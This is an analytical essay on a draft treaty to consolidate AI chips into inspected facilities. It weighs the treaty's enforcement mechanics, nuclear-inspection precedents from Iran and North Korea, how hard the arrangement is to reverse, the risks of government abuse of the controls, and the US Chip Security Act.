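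HP's retreat in 2016 is the only case here where owners got a restriction lifted within weeks, and they did it through bad publicity. HP had to worry that customers would buy a different brand next time. Buyers of advanced AI chips have far fewer suppliers to choose from, and a legal restriction would presumably apply to all of them. Publicity might still work on an elected government, but chip owners in other countries would have little influence over that government.

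Owners could tell when a restriction had been removed. Miners measured their mining speed, GPS users checked their position, and printer owners tried a cheap cartridge. A training cap or a limit on a chip's speed would be similarly easy to test. But if a rule made chips report on their owners, the owners might not notice its removal.

Only GPS later moved to hardware built without the restriction. AI chips should be replaced faster than satellites, at least in frontier development, although owners could keep older chips for other work much longer. Civilians lost nothing when new satellites were built without Selective Availability, but the signature checks that let a government enforce a ruleset on chips also keep attackers from installing malicious firmware. A manufacturer that wanted to make a repeal permanent could leave the licensing circuits out of its next chip, but it would still need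 a signing key to send out security updates.

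## What consolidation builds, and what else monitored facilities can be used for

Nvidia, Sony and HP changed devices that stayed in their owners' homes and offices. Under consolidation, many owners' chips would instead sit in a building that somebody else runs and inspectors monitor. The people in charge there could restrict how owners use the chips without changing the firmware.

### The rules in Article V

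Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out consolidation. It applies to any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have fast links between them, or work together on a job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed the limit.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because of how long a cluster of that size takes to train a model. Their treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allows runs below 10²² without permission. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A smaller limit would be safer, but inspectors would have more trouble finding the clusters, and more of the clusters would belong to hobbyists.

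Each government would have 120 days to find its clusters, bring them into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips, with locations and, where available, serial numbers. Moving any chip afterwards would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body. Even broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction.

Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if their owners can make them secure enough, and clusters below 1,000 would have to move. The draft leaves open what happens to those in between. Scher and colleagues would deal with the largest clusters first, because those could be used to break the cap fastest.

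| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time needed to reach the 10²⁴ cap | Target date for registering it | Where the chips go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Stay |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Stay, if above this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Move, if below this size |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Move |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Move |

The last date is hard to reconcile with the treaty's 120-day deadline, which is probably unrealistic for the smallest clusters. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests a more gradual start, with 10 days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000. That would give intelligence services more time to find data centres, but also cheats more time to hide chips.

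### Why inspectors need the building

Scher and colleagues rule out remote checks for now because they expect well-funded states to try to cheat. Location checks like those in a region lock depend on a secret key inside the chip. MIRI's *Summary* warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract this key from a current chip and use it to fake the location. Inspectors standing next to the chip don't have to rely on the location it reports. More generally, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, and that inspections could begin immediately.

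The estimate of two to five years for secure on-chip alternatives comes from CNAS, which published it in early 2024. It refers to chips that could resist a capable state that would face serious consequences if caught. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025, so they counted the two to five years from then. That would make the technology ready between about 2027 and 2030, though less secure versions might take only months. Their caution looks reasonable so far. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of FlexHEG retrofit in under two years, but two years later FlexHEG is still a proposal.

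The argument is much weaker outside a treaty between rivals. MIRI points out that domestic companies are usually less willing to break the law than foreign states, so some of its verification tools would be excessive for them. A government that only wanted to regulate its own companies might manage with today's imperfect chip security, and would need some other reason to make universities give up their machines.

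### The cost of rehousing 1,000 chips

Consolidation sounds like a huge construction project, but for most chips it would not be. Scher and colleagues estimate that relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that just 13 large American sites held about 15 per cent of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI hardware.)

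At sites like these, governments would add cameras, bandwidth limiters and inspectors to existing buildings. Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Even if a data centre needed ten times as many, their pay would be tiny compared with the cost of the site, which Epoch AI estimates at about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The main burden on the owners would be giving outsiders access to the site.

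Small clusters are different. Suppose ten universities have 100 H100s each and must move them all into one monitored building.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them need 0.7 megawatts. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.82 to account for other equipment in and around the servers, which gives 1.27 megawatts. It estimates that cooling and electrical losses add about 40 per cent at peak in large AI data centres, so the building would need a supply of about 1.8 megawatts.

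New data centres in the United States and Canada cost between $8.9 million and $23.3 million per megawatt, excluding the chips, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. The figures come from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026). Developers usually count only the megawatts that reach the computing equipment, so the universities' building would cost roughly $11 million to $30 million. At the top of that range, it could cost nearly as much as the chips inside, which would cost about $31 million at mid-2025 prices.

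That is a lot for ten universities but not for the industry. If 1 per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents had to move into new buildings, the total would be $1.7 billion to $4.5 billion, and probably less, because newer chips use less power for the same computing. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025.

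Delivery time is the bigger obstacle. CRE Daily reports waits of 68 to 113 weeks for pad-mounted transformers, the ground-level type that a small site might use, and 60 to 100 weeks for generators. A transformer ordered on the day the treaty took effect would arrive 16 to 26 months later, long after the 120-day deadline.

The wait for a grid connection is harder to estimate. Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, reports an average of seven years in Northern Virginia, but that is for a 100-megawatt connection, more than 50 times what the universities need. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that data centres may have to wait years for full service or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. An interruptible supply might suit university research, since many jobs can save their progress and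 resume later.

Renting space would avoid the construction. The property firm CBRE forecast in mid-2026 that customers needing 250 to 500 kilowatts would pay more than $215 per kilowatt a month. At that price, space for the universities' 1.27 megawatts would cost about $3.3 million a year. But CBRE found only 1.4 per cent of capacity vacant in the first half of 2026, and its head of data-centre research for the Americas advises customers to start looking three years ahead, according to Channel Dive.

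A government in a hurry would probably put the chips in a large site it already monitored. The treaty would end the biggest training runs, which might free some power and cooling there. Scher and colleagues expect states to prepare facilities for incoming chips before the treaty takes effect, and suggest that governments could buy small owners' chips or subsidise their electricity. If an American owner refused, the government could take the chips by eminent domain, which lets it take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

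Consolidation is therefore slow and expensive mainly for small clusters that need new buildings. The large sites, which have most of the chips, need almost no construction. This makes the policy more practical than it sounds, but it also means that the need for construction would do little to slow a government that wanted to use those sites for something else.

### Who controls access

The control a building's operator gains depends on who administers the machines. In colocation, a common arrangement, customers rent space, electricity and cooling but run their own servers. The operator can unplug the machines but does not decide who logs in to them. In cloud computing, the operator runs the servers too. Article V does not settle which arrangement would apply.

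In the cloud version, a researcher at one of the ten universities signs in, and the operator's software checks the account against a list of permissions. The researcher submits a job, and a program called a scheduler assigns it to free chips. The software records who ran the job, when, and on how many chips, because the operator must bill customers or share out time fairly. If an administrator removes the researcher's permission, that researcher's next job will not start.

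Any shared computing centre needs these functions, and an administrator can change the rules in minutes. A one-line rule could exclude a newspaper's staff or everyone from a certain country, or stop jobs that use a particular model. If the operator also runs models for customers, it can filter the models' answers on its own servers. None of these changes requires a new building, new firmware or approval from a council of signers.

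The universities had software like this before the move, but they controlled it. If a minister had wanted to exclude a university's researcher, the university could have refused and made the minister go to court. After the move, the minister could ask the facility's operator instead. The operator has less reason to defend the researcher and may depend on the government for the facility's declared status.

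Scher and colleagues write that such rules could also bar countries outside the treaty from renting AI chips remotely or using AI models over the internet. This would serve the treaty by giving countries a reason to join. But to enforce it, operators would have to check where each customer came from, and they could later use the same check to exclude people for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

### What inspectors have to record

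The inspectors would also create records useful for other purposes. In compute accounting, a method Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, and inspectors verify part of it by rerunning some of the jobs on hardware that all sides trust. The data centre then shows that too little time is left over for a forbidden training run.

If accounting were the only safeguard, the register would have to cover most of a site's chip time. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ cap in 11.7 days, or about 280,000 chip-hours. The same chips provide 2.16 million chip-hours over 90 days, so inspectors would have to account for at least 87 per cent of that time to rule out a forbidden run. At a site with 100,000 H100s, they would have to account for more than 99.8 per cent, which means knowing something about nearly every customer's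 work.

A more private method is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. Training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange a lot of data, while a model that only answers questions sends out a little text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing anyone's code. But 128 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ cap on their own in about three months, so under this treaty the groups would have to be much smaller, or inspectors would also need some of the records.

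Medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, would be the least private. Developers would have to submit all their code and give officials supervised access to their data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Officially, either could refuse because the run used a training technique missing from an approved list. But an inspector who had read the code and seen the data would also know what the model was for, and could delay the run because of its purpose while citing a technical reason.

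### A threshold that can fall

The treaty could also come to apply to many more people. Its Director-General could lower the 16-chip limit at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approved it. This is a safeguard, since either country could end the change by withholding approval. But both might well approve, and Scher and colleagues already mention possibly lowering the limit to eight.

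Technical progress would require lowering the limit further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, and Scher and colleagues reject such monitoring as morally undesirable.

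This could become function creep without any change in the stated purpose. A government could go from inspecting data centres to inspecting homes, which is a different activity, through a series of small technical adjustments. Scher and colleagues hope to prevent this by restricting research into better training methods. That would keep the limit higher and reduce surveillance of hardware, but it would also require governments to monitor researchers.

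### Seizing or destroying the chips

Putting chips in known places also makes them easier to take. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because other states could more easily disable the chips of a country that broke the treaty, which might deter countries from breaking it. Article VII would also allow inspectors to retrofit chips with switches that the Executive Council could operate remotely, so consolidated chips might also end up with on-chip controls.

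If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier version of the treaty, would let the council require a country to give up AI hardware after finding a violation. As a last resort, other states could sabotage or seize clusters, or destroy them by military force. Such action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and a state that objected could complain to the council.

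Those limits protect states from each other. A government that wanted to punish one of its own universities would not need the treaty's enforcement powers. It could send the police, who would find the chips' address and serial numbers in the register. Police can also raid a university's own machine room, but they first have to know the chips are there, and a campus raid attracts more attention than removing a few racks from a data centre.

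Seizing chips is also harder to undo than cancelling an account. A court can order an operator to restore access, and the chips will work as before. If officials have destroyed the chips, the owner needs new ones, and the treaty would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Large sites are also exposed to foreign attack, and the IEA notes that attackers have already targeted data centres in conflict zones.

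### When cloud companies cut customers off

Nobody has run a consolidated AI chip facility under a treaty, but cloud companies have cut off customers under political or legal pressure. In three cases, the operator had to do very little to cut off a customer.

On 9 January 2021, three days after a mob stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would stop hosting it the following night. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence over several weeks and that Parler had no effective way to remove such material. Parler sued, arguing among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. On 21 January a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler came back online in mid-February with a different host.

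Parler survived because it could move to another provider. An owner with chips in a monitored facility could move them only to another declared site, and only after the treaty's officials approved the transfer. If the government were pressuring facilities to drop the owner, every operator in the country might refuse to take the chips.

In the second case, the pressure came from a government and the facts are in dispute. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, but had never stopped or suspended its services to the court as a whole. Microsoft's statement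 leaves unclear whether the company closed the account or the court did so to protect everyone else's. Either way, one country's sanctions affected a single official of an international body in another country. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source alternative.

In September 2025, Microsoft also cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, according to the company's president, Brad Smith. The Guardian had reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Smith said a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that the company had examined its own business records but not the customer's content.

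Many people welcomed this decision, and it may well have prevented harm. It also shows that an operator can work out much of what a customer is doing from ordinary records, then withdraw particular services while leaving others running. Operators of consolidated facilities would have both those records and the inspectors'. They might use the records to protect people under surveillance, but a government could also make them act against people it wanted to watch.

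These were commercial companies with contracts, reputations and competitors to consider. A declared facility could have stronger legal duties to its customers than Amazon had to Parler. But unless the treaty or national law created such duties, owners would have roughly the protection that cloud customers have now, with less freedom to leave.

### The treaty authors' reply on authoritarian rule

Scher and colleagues' main reply to the danger of authoritarian abuse is that the alternative is worse. They expect that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps together with government agencies. If the company kept control of it, one to ten people might gain unrivalled economic and military power, and it might never be possible to remove them. They argue that a treaty would prevent this and give societies time to develop better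 institutions.

They add that governments already hold comparable powers. The United States conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. The treaty's powers would therefore not be unprecedented, but this is not very reassuring, because powers granted for a narrow purpose can later be widened, as happened with those Sweden gave its police to watch a handful of suspected terrorists.

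The main reply is strong if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. A university that loses its chips to a vindictive minister is seriously wronged, but a later government can compensate it. Permanent rule by ten people would be far worse. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is close, or that it would give its owners so much power, have less reason to accept the risks of consolidation.

Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards such as multilateral control, but the treaty text applies them mostly to cheating by states. For example, the United States and China could each veto a change to the treaty's rules, but neither could use that veto to stop the other from mistreating chip owners at home. If foreign inspectors saw a government bar a university from using chips the university owned, they would have no obvious breach to report, because the treaty restricts training but does not guarantee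 access to chips.

The whistleblower protections have a similar gap. The version on If Anyone Builds It covers people who reveal hidden chips, banned training, false declarations and other treaty violations or extinction risks. It probably wouldn't cover an employee who revealed that officials were using a facility's records to follow journalists.

The later version has weaker confidentiality protections than the earlier one. Originally, the international agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. In the later version, the technical body would share that information with the United States and China to support their own checks. This may make cheating harder to hide, but it would also give agencies of both governments details of other people's research. If a treaty already in force were changed this way, Naarttijärvi would presumably call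 it a safeguard rollback.

One can accept Scher and colleagues' argument about superintelligence and still reject some features of the facilities. The treaty could let owners administer their own machines inside a monitored building, and could forbid operators from sharing job records with anyone except inspectors. It could also guarantee owners a place at another declared site if their operator turned them away. These changes would add work for inspectors, who would have to deal with many administrators instead of one, but the cap on training could stay the same.

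## Ending inspections and dispersing consolidated chips

A country that has gathered its AI chips into monitored facilities could undo the arrangement in three ways. It could shut out the inspectors and leave the chips where they are. It could lift the duty to keep chips in declared facilities, so that owners may move them. Or the chips could be moved out until the monitored buildings no longer hold most of the country's computing capacity. These steps take very different amounts of time, and different people have the power to take them.

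| What ends | Who can end it | Time once they have decided | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' access | The host state | Days | Sanctions or attack, and gaps in the records |
| The duty to keep chips in declared facilities | The treaty's leading members, then national legislatures | A day if the parties agreed conditions in advance, otherwise as long as the bargaining lasts | Whatever the parties demand in return |
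| The concentration of hardware | Chip owners, once the duty has ended | Days or weeks if a room with enough power is waiting, more than a year if not | Transport, idle chips and electrical equipment |

No country has tried any of this with AI chips, but several have done comparable things with nuclear equipment. Reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) often give the exact dates of those steps.

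### Shutting out the inspectors

In July 2007 North Korea shut down its nuclear complex at Yongbyon under an agreement with five other countries. An IAEA team confirmed that five nuclear facilities had stopped operating, and it put seals on them (IAEA, 2007).

The inspectors could stay only as long as North Korea let them. In September 2008, at its request, they removed their seals and cameras from the plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. North Korea planned to bring nuclear material into the plant a week later, according to the IAEA (2008). Soon afterwards North Korea barred the inspectors from the whole complex with immediate effect, according to a further IAEA statement (2008). It let them back in within days, after the United States removed it from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. On 14 April 2009 North Korea told the inspectors that it was ending all cooperation. They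 removed every seal and switched off the cameras on 15 April and left the country on 16 April, the IAEA reported. They have not returned, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

Iran ended in stages the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 deal that lifted its nuclear sanctions, which went beyond its ordinary safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), Iran stopped honouring the additional commitments in February 2021 but let the cameras run, with the recordings under seal inside Iran. The agency hoped to use the recordings if Iran ever returned to the deal. On 8 June 2022 Iran wrote that the equipment, including 27 cameras, had to be removed, and inspectors took down the first of the cameras the next day. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove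 monitoring cameras* reports that about 40 other cameras stayed because they came under the older safeguards agreement.

The agency warned that it could tolerate a gap of no more than three to four weeks. After that, it would need much stricter measures to check whether Iran had declared everything it made. A host state can readmit inspectors whenever it likes, but they will still not know what happened while they were away.

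As of mid-November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, or into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared that year, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The draft chip treaty would leave host states with much the same practical power. Article VII requires them to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify, but a state that had just expelled the inspectors would probably ignore this requirement. The treaty also provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours, but these need a consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

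Inspections can also end for lack of money. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) put the cost of the additional work in Iran at €9.2 million a year, which is very little compared with what AI data centres cost. But in 2016 all of it had to come from contributions outside the regular budget, and by late February the agency had €8.8 million available. Scher and colleagues propose that the members of the Executive Council fund their inspectorate, so either of the first two members could leave it without enough money to operate by withholding funds.

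A chip owner can't do any of this. A university that covered the inspectors' cameras would put its government in breach of the treaty, and the police would presumably step in well before any diplomats did. If inspectors lost access for some other reason, such as a budget dispute, a government that obeyed Article VII would have to switch off the university's chips.

The university might not even benefit if its government expelled the inspectors. The facility's operator would still control who could log in and have the records of past jobs. The main change would be that no foreigners were in the building to see how the government used that control and those records.

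A chip facility could log every job but keep the logs sealed, like Iran's recordings, unless a dispute arose. This would make the records less dangerous because neither the government nor the inspectors could browse them routinely. But nobody could check the sealed logs for gaps until it was too late to fill them. In June 2021, an incident at an Iranian centrifuge workshop damaged some of the IAEA's equipment and destroyed data, and the agency could not rule out that the workshop had produced something before new cameras arrived that December.

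### Lifting the duty

A legal duty can end in a day if the parties have already settled what would end it. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal listed the steps Iran had to take before earlier Security Council resolutions would end. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had taken them, and seven resolutions ended the same day without another vote. The deal was then six months old, but negotiating it had taken years.

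The chip treaty has no such list. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), among other conditions, but they leave the details open. Under their draft, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Executive Council reaches consensus. The United States and China could therefore free every member from the duty in a single meeting, and either could block the change. Other countries could only make non-binding recommendations. After an amendment ended the duty, each country would still have to repeal any national law it had passed to carry it out.

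### Putting the machines back

Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, show how long it takes to restore hardware that a state has put into storage. The 2015 deal required Iran to cut the number installed from more than 19,000 to 6,104, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. The deal let Iran keep the rest, which it stored in another hall at its Natanz plant, where the IAEA could monitor them. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* cites an estimate that workers initially removed about 147 of the most common type a day.

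The machines that went into storage included two linked groups of 164 more advanced centrifuges, according to the IAEA (2016). The United States left the deal in 2018. On 8 September 2019 Iran announced that it would reinstall the piping for two groups of the same types and size, and the IAEA (2019) confirmed that preparations had begun that day. Workers were putting centrifuges back by 25 September, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring* report of 26 September 2019. This was 17 days after the announcement and more than three and a half years after the machines went into storage.

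Iran moved even faster at its Fordow plant, where 1,044 centrifuges had stayed in place without uranium. On 5 November 2019 it asked inspectors to come the next day. They watched workers connect a cylinder of uranium gas to two groups of centrifuges that had been spinning empty since January 2016, according to another IAEA report (2019).

North Korea had gone further than storage. A few months after the shutdown, its workers began disabling the main Yongbyon facilities under American technical supervision to make a restart harder, according to a report published by the Nautilus Institute (2008). North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in 2008, but the reactor ran again in August 2013. 38 North's *Nuclear Safety Problems at North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Facility?* (2014) identifies the cooling system as a key hurdle to the restart. But North Korea announced the restart only in April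 2013, and it seems not to have decided on it for most of the four years after the inspectors left, so the demolition may have delayed the restart by only months.

Chips should be easier to move than centrifuges. In the earlier example of ten universities that had to put 1,000 H100s into one building, each university's share would fill 13 ordinary eight-chip servers. A few people could probably unplug them, drive them back to campus and have them running within days if the university had kept its old machine room and electricity supply. If it had turned the room into offices, it could have to wait 16 to 26 months for a transformer, the same delay that slowed the original move.

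Chips may also lose value before their owner gets them back. Scher and colleagues write that AI chips typically have a life cycle of only a few years, so after a decade of consolidation, the university might get back useless chips. Their treaty would slow this decline by banning research into more powerful chips. Old chips would still wear out, but they would not be outclassed.

The chips at the largest sites would not need to be moved back, since they would never have left. If a government wanted to disperse them anyway, workers removing 147 servers a day, the pace of Iran's centrifuge workers, could clear a site with 100,000 H100s in 85 days. Finding other buildings with as much power would be harder, and few owners would want to pay for them.

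### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In Iran and North Korea, the state that threw out the inspectors also controlled the equipment, so reversal meant a government escaping outside control. With consolidated chips, the owner may be a company or a university, and it may want to escape the government's control. How quickly Iran removed cameras is useful evidence of how a state could leave a chip regime, but it is almost no help in estimating how long a university would need to get its chips back from an unwilling minister.

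Most of Iran's surplus centrifuges were in storage, but chips in monitored facilities would also be in daily use, so a state would not have to reinstall them. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in four weeks, roughly the longest gap the IAEA said it could tolerate in Iran. That is about 240 times the treaty's cap on a training run.

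Inspectors returning to an AI facility would also have less to find than nuclear inspectors do. Enrichment leaves traces of uranium that inspectors can swab from a plant's surfaces, but a training run produces a file, which someone can copy elsewhere and delete. If the file was a dangerous model, letting the inspectors back in would not undo the harm.

### Measuring how hard a reversal is

Researchers on nuclear disarmament have studied how to prevent reversal, so that a state can't rebuild weapons it has given up. The idea that disarmament should be irreversible came from arms control talks between Washington and Moscow in the 1990s. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, published by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, explains that complete irreversibility is technically impossible because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make the weapons.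 A state with enough time and resources could always rebuild them if it was willing to endure the international backlash.

It is therefore more useful to ask how irreversible a particular step is. The University of York credits a 2011 study by David Cliff, Hassan Elbahtimy and Andreas Persbo with placing disarmament on a spectrum, based on the time, cost and difficulty of rearming. Deeper and wider dismantling is harder to reverse. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) notes that much of the later work has focused on arms control, law and verification, and develops a framework for what irreversibility might mean in practice.

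By these measures, the limits at Fordow were easy to reverse, since the centrifuges there were still spinning. Putting centrifuges in storage was slightly harder to reverse. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that under the deal Iran would need 7 to 13 months to make enough material for a bomb. It based the shorter time on the assumption that Iran would reinstall one stored type of centrifuge. Keeping those centrifuges instead of destroying them made the limits easier to reverse.

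For chips, it also matters how visible a reversal would be. Backlash can deter a state only if others notice what it is doing, and a slow reversal gives no warning if nobody sees it. The treaty paper estimates that intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A state could therefore hide a large site's chips fairly quickly by moving them into a hundred buildings of 1,000 each, although chips in separate buildings are less suited to large training runs.

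New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that it makes little sense to demand irreversibility when it is impossible, and doubts that irreversible disarmament would be good in itself. It points out that states acquire nuclear weapons deliberately. Their reasons for doing so could presumably return. This doubt applies more strongly to chip controls, because people disagree much more about whether the danger is real.

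### How concentration can fade without demolition

Physical concentration can disappear even if nobody moves a single old chip. Suppose the monitored sites hold all of a country's AI computing capacity on the day the duty ends. Total capacity then doubles every d months, and every new chip goes somewhere else. After t months the total is 2^(t/d) times what it was, while the old sites have the same capacity as before. Their share of the total is

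2^(−t/d).

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the old sites' share of that capacity would fall to 30 per cent in a year and 9 per cent in two. Their share would remain much higher if growth were slower.

| Months after the duty ends | Share if capacity doubles every 7 months | Share if it doubles every 12 months | Share if it doubles every 24 months |
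|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30% | 50% | 71% |
| 24 | 9% | 25% | 50% |
| 36 | 3% | 13% | 35% |

Dispersing the chips would weaken whoever ran the old sites. An operator with nearly all of a country's capacity could cut a newspaper off from AI computing altogether, while one with 9 per cent could cut off only customers who couldn't go elsewhere.

The old chips would be as powerful as ever, though. For a related reason, Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring only newly made chips would not be enough. New chips might soon outnumber existing ones, but the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A site that could break the training cap in three hours could still do so after its share of the world's chips had become tiny.

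The formula fails if governments restrict production. While the treaty is in force, new chips must go into declared facilities, so the share held outside them cannot grow. The Executive Council could also use its power over chip production to allow only replacements and modest expansion. If governments lifted the requirement to use declared facilities but kept a limit of 5 per cent a year on capacity growth, capacity would take about 14 years to double. After three years, the old sites would still have 86 per cent of it.

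It also fails if electricity and buildings are scarce, because the old sites already have both. Suppose a fraction f of new capacity goes into them. Their share after t months is then

f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/d),

which never falls below f. If half of new capacity went to the old sites and the total doubled every seven months, they would still have 55 per cent after two years.

This seems quite likely. If the old sites began with the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers have delivered worldwide, two years of doubling every seven months would add about 146 million more. At the 1.8 kilowatts per H100 in the universities' building, the added chips would need about 260 gigawatts, more than half of average US electricity demand. Newer chips use less power for the same computing, but even a third of that would be nearly 90 gigawatts. Owners in a hurry would put chips wherever they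 could get power, and a former monitored facility would often be the best place available.

### Destroying chips and factories

Governments could make it much harder to return to unrestricted AI by destroying the hardware instead of monitoring it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure.

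Most of that delay would come from losing the factories. If total capacity doubles every seven months, manufacturers will add as much capacity in the next seven months as all existing chips provide today. Destroying every chip but leaving the factories running would therefore set the world back only about seven months, if production continued at the same pace.

Chip factories are hard to replace because so few companies can do each step of chipmaking. Scher and colleagues note that ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and that TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for manufacturing the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips use. A country that wanted to start again would have to recreate all of this, which Scher and colleagues call a "lengthy and conspicuous process". It would have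 no obvious substitute for ASML's machines, whereas North Korea could find another way to cool a reactor.

The treaty's drafters decided against this. They think inspectors can track chips and verify their use, so they doubt the extra delay is worth giving up everything people now do with AI chips. They also mention a middle option, a ban on making new chips. That would reduce the risk that new chips go missing, but the world would lose their benefits, and existing capacity would shrink as old chips wore out.

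Destroying the chips prevents some abuses, because a minister can no longer deny a university access to them or read records of new jobs run on them. But destruction also leaves everyone without the chips, including the university, which is no better off than if the minister had taken them.

### Who gains from a slow reversal

People who worry about superintelligence mostly fear a breakout, in which a state abandons the rules and builds it before anyone can intervene. A slower reversal would give other countries more time to respond with sanctions, sabotage or force, but monitored chips leave them little. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a country with working chips might break out too quickly for others to stop it, but they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough.

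They also list ways to slow a state down, such as putting key AI infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owners' government left the treaty. This would make a sudden breakout harder, but it would leave a university's chips vulnerable to two governments instead of one.

Slow reversal is a drawback for people who fear abuse of the controls. Suppose voters replace a government that has used monitored facilities to punish its critics. The new government can quickly restore access to chips that are still running, but if the old one scattered or sold them, owners could wait a year or two. If the old government helped destroy the world's chips and factories, the new one might leave office before it could offer anyone a replacement.

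The two groups disagree less about letting owners move chips from one monitored facility to another. Such a move lets an owner leave an abusive operator without increasing the number of unmonitored chips, so it doesn't bring a breakout closer. The draft treaty already gives transfers within and between member countries a presumption of approval, so an owner could leave within weeks if another facility was willing to take the chips.

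## How laws and sales terms widen chip controls or bring them to an end

The chip treaty is only a draft, but the United States is close to requiring checks on where exported AI chips end up. These checks don't need tamper-proof chips or inspected buildings. Members of Congress have been rewriting the proposed requirement since May 2025, and Nvidia has started to demand location checks from some customers before any law requires them.

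### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version of the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga wrote a nearly identical House bill with the same title. Both bills would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced AI chips. The Secretary would also have up to a year to study additional mechanisms, then two years to make exporters fit any that seemed appropriate.

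Three of the study's purposes concerned existing rules: improving compliance with export law, preventing unauthorised use of chips, and identifying smugglers' middlemen. The fourth covered "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Secretary saw fit to pursue. The Secretary had to examine ways to verify a chip's workload and to modify illicitly acquired chips, which could include switching them off. A law for finding smuggled chips could have led to a rule about what chips compute within about three years, without another vote in Congress.

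Huizenga's discussion draft of August 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), dropped those two items from the study but kept the open-ended purpose. It also added a clause under which nothing in the draft was to be read as requiring the Secretary to demand mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing is another name for a region lock).

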